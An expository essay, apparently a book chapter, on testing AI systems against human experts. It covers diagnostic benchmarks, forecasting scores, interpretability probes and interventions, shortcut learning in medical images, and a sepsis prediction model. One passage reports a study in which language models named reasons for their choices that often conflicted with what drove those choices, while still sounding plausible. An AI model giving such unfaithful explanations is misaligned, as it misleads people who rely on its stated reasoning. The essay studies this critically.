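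Two other attending physicians read each patient's whole record, including later visits, to settle the final diagnosis, and then graded the lists. To hide who had written each list, a program put them all in the same format and spelled out abbreviations. The graders also tried to guess the source of each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and was correct for 15.2%, which Brodeur and colleagues take as evidence that the blinding worked. But if both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed on only 16.4% and was right about 93% of the time, so may have known who wrote roughly one list in six. The other grader guessed on 5.6% and was right only slightly more than half the time.

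### How much 76 cases can show

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the first doctor about 42, a difference of 11.8 percentage points. If o1 and the doctor had seen two separate groups of 76 patients, the 95% margin around that difference would be

1.96 × √(0.671 × 0.329 / 76 + 0.553 × 0.447 / 76) = 0.154,

or about 15 points. The interval would run from about −4 to 27, so the difference could easily be luck. Against the second doctor the gap was 17.1 points with the same margin, which just excludes zero.

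But this calculation ignores the fact that o1 and the doctors were tested on the same patients. Patients easy enough for everyone to get right, or hard enough for everyone to get wrong, don't help show who is better. A paired test therefore uses only the patients that either o1 or the doctor got right, but not both. If the two were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that was right on any of these patients.

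The totals of 51 and 42 don't reveal how many such patients there were. These three possibilities all fit them:

| Only o1 right | Only the doctor right | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 15 | 6 | 8% |
| 34 | 25 | 30% |

In the first row, o1 was right about every patient the doctor got right and nine more, which would be strong evidence that o1 is more accurate. In the last row, the two disagreed about most of the patients, so a lead of nine would be weak evidence. Comparisons like this should therefore report how many patients only o1 got right and how many only the doctor got right, as well as the two percentages.

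Brodeur and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model that can give each patient a separate level of difficulty and so works much like pairing. They found significant differences at the first two stages. That result covers the comparisons with both doctors and the older model GPT-4o together, so it does not show a significant advantage over each doctor separately.

The experiment included only two doctors, and no test on these patients can make up for that. The two doctors differed by 5 to 9 points, depending on the stage, while o1 led the better one by 3 to 12. With a different pair, o1's lead might have been much larger or might have disappeared. The experiment is good evidence that o1 can match attending physicians at this task and often do better, but weaker evidence of the size of its lead over doctors in general.

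In the early version, Brodeur and colleagues reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", although their results on the six unpublished cases and on the dangerous diagnoses were inconclusive. The journal version no longer uses "superhuman" in the title or text, and it lists both results among the study's limitations. Its abstract still states that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, which overstates the findings given those two results.

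### A simulated patient

A doctor who receives a finished case file doesn't have to decide what to ask or which tests to order, which is a large part of diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a test that includes these decisions by turning 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A participant starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis.

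A language model called the Gatekeeper plays the patient and the laboratory. It has the full case file and is instructed to reveal a finding only when asked. In early trials it replied "not available" when the file had no answer, but this showed what the original doctors had not investigated, so the researchers had it invent plausible results instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

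The Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, and the test results it invents fit the case, whereas a real patient's tests sometimes show a misleading abnormality unrelated to the illness. A participant who orders many tests may therefore get less confusing results than a doctor would on a ward.

A second language model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct and is meant to indicate that the patient's treatment would remain largely the same. The Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, the same model that produced many of the diagnoses, so it could have favoured answers like its own. Doctors checked the Judge's scores by grading 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 by people. They disagreed with the Judge on five of the 112, and thought it was too strict in four of those.

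Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One tracks the most likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches costs and a fifth checks for mistakes. Running on o3, the system diagnosed 81.9% of the cases correctly, and 85.5% when it combined the answers of several panels working in parallel. Doctors averaged 19.9%. But o3 scored 78.6% without the panel, so nearly all of the lead over the doctors came from the underlying model. The panel mainly helped by cutting the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 per case to $4,735.

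The human score came from 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and the rest hospital generalists. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They were not allowed to look anything up, because the cases and their answers are online. The best doctor was right 41% of the time.

In practice, a family doctor would refer most of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and write that one doctor can't realistically be expected to master such a wide range of cases. They leave open whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison. They also point out that no patient in the set was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose serious disease in patients who have none.

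### What changed when doctors could look things up

*Science* published an expanded version of the study on October 22, 2026. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* reports that doctors in this version correctly diagnosed 22% of the published cases without outside help and 36% when they could consult reference works and the internet, while the MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed about 83%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives more exact figures of 83.2% for the system and 36.1% for doctors with those resources.

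The ban had therefore made the doctors look considerably worse than they would with their usual resources. Lifting it could inflate their score, since a doctor who searches for an unusual set of symptoms might find the published case itself, but that can't explain why the system won. A lead of 47 points over more than 300 cases is also far too large to be luck. It remains uncertain how the system would compare with the specialists who normally handle such patients. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that neither specialists nor medical teams took part.

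The expanded study also included 325 less exotic cases from an emergency department's records. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and the doctors 46.8%. These cases are closer to ordinary practice but are not a random sample of emergency patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the researchers started from 488 records of patients admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They excluded patients who had gone straight to intensive care and set aside 163 records for development. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, or 18%, so some reference answers in the other cases may also be wrong.

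As in the first study, most of the lead over the doctors came from the underlying model. On the published cases, OpenAI's newer model GPT-5 scored 78.9% with only a short prompt, and UA.News reports that the panel added about four points. On the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. It helped weaker models much more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

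Doctors scored 46.8% in Microsoft's simulation, while the two doctors who read emergency records in the Boston experiment scored between 50% and 79%. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. The Boston doctors could list five diagnoses and read notes by colleagues who had examined the patient, while those in the simulation had to gather the facts by typing questions and then commit to one answer. The gap between machine and doctor was also larger in the simulation, at 33.5 points compared with 3 to 20 in Boston. A figure such as "doctors are right 47% of the time" therefore applies only under the rules of the test that produced it.

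Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to the system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. Trials in real care are needed to find out whether patients do better when their doctors use such systems.

### Forecasts that events can settle

A recorded case already has an answer, which a model may have seen or a grader may have got wrong. Forecasts of future events avoid much of this problem because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made, and later events usually reveal it without a panel of experts.

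Hurricane tracks are a good example because the error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. Suppose a network and a team of official forecasters each predict the positions of ten storms two days ahead, and the network's average error is 90 kilometres while the forecasters' is 100. For a fair comparison, the two averages must cover the same storms at the same times, or one side could look better by skipping the difficult ones.

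If the network and the experts each issue 20 forecasts for each of a season's ten storms, the 200 pairs of forecasts are not independent. An error in predicting the winds that steer a storm will probably make the network's forecasts of that storm wrong for days. Comparing results storm by storm is safer. If the network did better on seven of the ten storms, that season would be only weak evidence that it is the better forecaster, because two equally good forecasters would produce a split at least that uneven about 34% of the time.

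Official forecasters normally look at computer models before issuing their own forecast, so their accuracy partly reflects the models' skill. This makes them harder to beat than people forecasting without models. If they saw the network's predicted track and still did worse than the network, their changes to that track made the forecast less accurate on average.

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities instead, such as the chance that a government will fall before June. These are often scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose ten events are about equally likely and seven of them happen. A forecaster who said 70% every time averages (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. One who said 90% averages (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) /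 10 = 0.25, which is worse because she scores 0.81 on each of the three events that did not happen, while the first forecaster scores 0.49.

An AI program can win a forecasting tournament without being more skilled than the human entrants. If 100 equally skilled entrants compete and 30 of them are AI programs, one of the programs will finish first 30% of the time. Luck also matters more when questions are related. If 20 of them depend on the same election, an entrant who happens to give the winner a high probability gains on all 20. A better test is to choose one program before the questions open and compare its average score over many unrelated questions with that of the human forecasters who had the best earlier records.

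## Finding out what the network has learned

The clinic's count of 87 ill people doesn't show whether its network responds to an early sign of disease or to a scanner's mark. To find out, researchers can read the numbers inside the network, change some of them and see whether the decision changes, or try to reproduce the decisions with a simpler procedure.

### Reading concepts from the network's activity

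When a network processes a case, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a small formula that researchers train to predict some fact about the case from the activations alone, without changing the network's parameters. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test whether a network trained only by self-play had learned concepts that human players use. They wrote functions to compute 116 chess concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took others, such as king safety, from Stockfish. For each concept and each layer, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict the concept on up to 100,000 positions, then tested it on other positions.

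A probe's good score doesn't always show that the network has learned a concept, because some facts are easy to read directly from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board position and on an untrained network with random parameters. For many concepts, these probes did badly while those on the trained network's activations did well, so the trained network must have learned to compute something closely related to the concept. The scores usually stopped rising about halfway through the network. The later layers were either choosing a move or computing things that were not on the researchers' list, and most of the patterns found there remain unexplained.

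A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. One of Stockfish's concepts, "imbalance", scores each side's mix of pieces. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and it was almost unrelated to the network's evaluation of a position.

A finding about one network may also be an accident of its training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as high a probability. Strong players consider the two replies equally good. Someone who inspected only one of these networks might have concluded that its usual reply was the better move.

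### Changing the activity and watching the decision

Researchers can test whether a network uses some piece of information by altering the activations that carry it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with the Leela Chess Zero network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They ran the network without search to find out whether it considers future moves or only recognises patterns in the current position.

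In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on the square g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until two moves later.

The researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed. They then reran it on the puzzle, but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. In a middle layer, replacing the activations for the square of the third move (counting both players' moves) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move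 lands, the most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% only to about 37%. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

These results come from about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of an initial 900,000, selected because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. They are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not that it usually chooses its moves this way. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to the fifth and seventh moves, although the probes are less accurate for later moves and the seventh seems to be near the network's limit.

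An intervention can show that some part of a network matters to a decision without showing what that part does. Removing a radio's fuse stops the music, even though the fuse doesn't produce it. Jenner and colleagues have stronger evidence because they predicted which square would matter, and the probes and other interventions supported the same explanation.

A network may compute the right answer and still not give it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but the network finally chose another. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Its second output, which estimates who will win, also rated the position after the correct move above the position after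 the chosen move in 97.0% of them.

Most of the correct moves involved giving up a piece, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play. When they pushed the activations away from safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that the altered network plays better chess, because the original network had failed every puzzle in the set and no change could have lowered its score.

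### Fitting a simpler model to the decisions

A surrogate model is a simple procedure that researchers fit to a network's answers. Goldberg's formulas were surrogates for psychologists, and the same method works on a network without access to its activations.

McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights on the pieces were close to the values beginners learn. When they used a broader set of concepts, material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and gave a similar account before seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly,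 and the next one evaluated it well but was weaker on king safety than its successor.

A surrogate can match a network's decisions most of the time and still be a poor account of how the network makes them. One that never flagged anyone would match the screening specialist's decisions for 94% of the people she saw. A more sensible surrogate can still pick out the wrong feature. If the patients with the scanner's mark are also the oldest, a rule based on age may match the network's decisions as well as one based on the mark. To tell the two rules apart, the clinic needs young patients with the mark and old patients without it.

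### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. The weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a position shows the concept. To find candidate concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had rejected, and looked for a list with as few nonzero weights as possible that scored the chosen line higher at every step. For example, if two activations are 3 and 1 in the chosen line and 1 and 2 in a rejected one, a weight of 1 on the first and 0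 on the second gives scores of 3 and 1. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two late versions of it disagreed about the best move.

Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To remove the useless ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Training on a concept's positions improved the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the benefit did not come only from copying a stronger player.

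The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran both grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the grandmasters'. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. But the filter used only a sample of human games, so a concept could pass it and still turn up occasionally in human play.

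The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
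|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before studying the solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards. The grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

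All four players improved, but the study is too small to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far luck could shift the average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because with gains in whole puzzles and this many rises and falls, the standard error can't be much below 0.32. That would put the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

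The study also had no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for their network students but not for the grandmasters, and they describe the human experiment as a proof of concept.

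### How Go players changed

Go provides evidence from far more people. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, partly with a move that the program had estimated a person would play only once in 10,000 times, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The public could use strong Go programs from 2017, and players began to train with them.

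*Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of players' individual decisions had been fairly stable, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Players might have improved for other reasons, such as the publicity around Lee's defeat. A study by Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to the programs with Korean players doing military service, who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than the grandmaster study provides, although players in the army may also have had less time to practise.

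People did more than copy individual moves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a marked increase in new opening ideas in human games between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. New moves also tended to be good. But human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and a player can memorise a program's opening without understanding it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* also notes that the changes in openings look subtler when compared with the game's longer history.

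### Turning predictions into hypotheses about judges

A network that predicts decisions from photographs gives people nothing to study that is comparable to a Go program's moves. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found a way to get ideas from such a network that people could put into words. They trained it on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

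To find out what in the faces mattered, the researchers used a second network that generates realistic faces. They gradually altered a generated face to raise or lower the first network's predicted chance of jail, then showed people pairs of faces from the high and low ends of that prediction. When participants described the differences, many said that one face looked better groomed. Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and defendants with higher ratings were less likely to go to jail, even after the researchers controlled for demographic traits and for facial features that psychologists already knew about. The researchers repeated the procedure while holding grooming constant and found a second feature, a fuller or heavier face, which was also associated with a lower chance of jail.

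This avoids much of the trouble with explaining a network, because the final test doesn't involve the network. If the participants had misread the altered faces, their description would probably have failed to predict what judges did with real defendants. The test still doesn't prove that judges respond to grooming itself, since well-groomed defendants may also differ in their clothes, their manner or their lawyers. Because the network learned from judges' decisions, the result is about judges and gives no reason to think that badly groomed defendants are more likely to miss court.

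### Explanations that mislead

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The maps are popular in medical imaging because a bright patch over a tumour looks like evidence that the network found it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely.

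Some methods passed, but the maps from others, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, which would be there whatever the network had learned. The 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues) cites this result among its reasons for caution about such methods. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's parameters and still highlight the wrong thing.

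Language models can explain their decisions in words, which are easier to follow than a coloured image but no more certain to be accurate. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four families of models pairs of invented options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They asked the models to choose one option and name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers then fitted a surrogate to each model's choices and used it to work out which attribute had counted most in new cases.

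Suppose drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, one level worse on safety, and equal otherwise. If the surrogate gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, the total is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in favour of A. The surrogate then predicts that the model will choose A about 62% of the time, mainly because of efficacy. If the model chooses A and its output gives safety as the reason, that explanation doesn't fit its earlier choices.

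The surrogates predicted 80.4% of the new choices correctly, but the attribute the model named matched the surrogate's only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% to 85% depending on the model and the subject. The models almost never named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their reasons sounded sensible even when they did not match the surrogate's.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the surrogate's errors. When the surrogate predicts the wrong choice, it also picks an attribute that favours the option the model did not choose, and the model is unlikely to cite that attribute when explaining its choice. If all the matches came from the 80.4% of cases that the surrogate predicted correctly, agreement in those cases would be about 76% (61.0 / 80.4). Nearly a quarter of the model's stated reasons in those cases would still conflict with the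 best available account of its choices.

Researchers also use language models to explain other networks. Splitting a large model's activity into features, as Monroe and colleagues did for chess, can produce from 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many for people to inspect. So one language model describes each feature and another grades the description. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that there are no correct descriptions to check either model against. They suggest looking for agreement between several independently generated descriptions and having people examine selected cases, but accept that the descriptions may agree because they share a bias.

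### Rudin and London on readable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use models that are readable from the start rather than rely on explanations of opaque networks. She argues that an explanation simple enough to follow must be wrong about some cases, because if it always matched the network, people could use the explanation and discard the network.

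Rudin's best evidence is that readable models often lose little or no accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, can draw on more than 100 pieces of information about a defendant. She describes a three-rule model that does about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules against his own record and point out a clerical error, which is much harder with a secret formula. But neither model is very accurate, so the comparison may mainly show that these records contain little for a more complex model to find.

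The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that knowledge of causes in medicine is often so incomplete that a treatment's tested record is a better reason to trust it than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they used lithium for bipolar disorder because it worked. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. A randomised trial then found that the drugs increased deaths.

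The two sides can draw different lessons from a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It treated asthma as a sign of low risk, because hospitals had given patients with asthma intensive care and more of them had survived. Doctors noticed the mistake because they could read the model. London answers that the prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, and that the hospital should have tested whether the model could identify who could safely go home. Such a test could have exposed the problem, but possibly only after some patients with asthma had gone home, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk.

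When a readable model is as accurate as a network, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the network. London and Rudin disagree in practice about tasks where the readable model is less accurate, and these are more likely to involve images or sound than tables of facts. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that support an answer by matching patches of the new image to similar patches in training pictures. A doctor can look at both patches, but the network still uses a great many parameters to compute their similarity.

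London's standard is also harder to meet than it may sound. There are records of what happened to patients who took aspirin and lithium, but there are none yet for patients treated using a network that has only outscored doctors on old cases.

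## Searching for the cases on which it fails

A high score on old cases doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose networks A and B each read 10,000 scans and get about 95% of them right. A's errors are spread roughly at random. B is right on about 97% of 9,700 scans but only 30% of the other 300, which all come from patients with a metal implant. B still gets 9,409 + 90 = 9,499 scans right overall, but it is wrong on 70% of the scans from patients with implants. Scanning one of these patients again probably won't help, because the implant will still be there.

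A small test could easily miss this, because only about six of 200 scans picked at random would show an implant. Researchers therefore have to look for such failures on purpose. They can score groups of cases separately, bring in cases from other hospitals or later years, edit cases to see whether the answer changes, or search for inputs that the network gets wrong.

### Scoring groups separately

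Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues tested a network that had learned to find collapsed lungs from a large public collection of X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2020). Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, because the network was partly detecting the drain.

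The drain and the scanner's mark in the clinic example are both shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but have no lasting link to what is being judged. Drains are a particularly unhelpful shortcut because a patient who has one already has a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance also fell on two public collections when researchers left out the images with drains, and it lists pen marks on photographs of skin as another shortcut.

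This kind of test works only for groups that someone has thought of and can identify. The X-rays came with labels for diseases but not for drains, so someone had to look for the drains. Small groups also give noisy results. If a network is right about 16 of 20 patients in a group, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. A team that checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the network is equally accurate on all of them.

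### The asthma patients

Scoring a group separately can also give false reassurance. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk came from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

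The researchers spotted the asthma pattern in another of the project's programs, which learned readable rules. The pattern reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma had usually received.

Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 15% would die without it. A network that predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients matches the records. It would pass a test on asthma patients alone and a test on next year's patients from the same hospitals. But if a hospital used the network to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients it sent home would lose the intensive care that had kept their risk at 5%, and 15% of them would die.

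This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a network was trained on and the cases it is used on. Here the network's own decisions would cause the shift. A team can look for such problems by asking, for each group the network rates as safe, what people did for that group that they would stop doing if they followed the network.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, though nobody had seen it in them. They chose logistic regression for the planned trial. That model had also learned the pattern, but they could fix it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks as well, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps for pregnant women.

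There was some reason to worry. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

### X-rays from another hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

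To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own in the same way (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). In one of their two training collections, the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the few hundred with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites. The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

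Simpler models lost as much performance. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray, so harder-to-see cases did not fully explain it. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the American collection, even though the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

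The researchers then edited images to identify the shortcuts. X-rays carry a marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the sources. When they swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only about four had a larger effect than the marker for the uninfected patient, and none did for the infected patient. Although this test used a single pair of images, it gives direct evidence that the marker affected the decision, which a saliency map alone could not provide.

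Even a good score at a new hospital would not have shown that the networks relied on signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and that this ability carries over to new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old hospital and the new one, a network can do better than chance at both by recognising men. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that the published version reached the same conclusion about models other teams had proposed.

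Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that simply adding data may not help. More X-rays from the same two sources would carry the same markers.

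### When the disease is rarer

A procedure can also do worse at a new clinic without relying on any shortcut. Suppose a procedure with the screening specialist's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% moves from her clinic, where 100 of every 10,000 people were ill, to one where only 20 are:

| | 100 ill per 10,000 | 20 ill per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 499 |
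| Total flagged | 575 | 515 |
| Share of those flagged who are ill | 14% | 3% |

The first clinic follows up about seven people to find one who is ill, and the second follows up 32. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are the same at both clinics, so a team that compared only those numbers would miss that the predicted probabilities are wrong at the second. The odds of illness there are about a fifth of those at the first, so a score that corresponds to a 10% risk at the first clinic corresponds to a risk of about 2% at the second.

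All this assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, which is often untrue. If the second clinic sees people at an earlier stage, their scans may show fainter signs, and the procedure will then catch fewer than 16 of the 20.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. The program was a weighted formula, not a neural network, but the way to test it is the same.

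*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

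Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, and part from the patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the program produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

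Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses many small decision trees and can be adjusted to a hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which it outperformed at every site. The researchers found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with a group's rate of sepsis.

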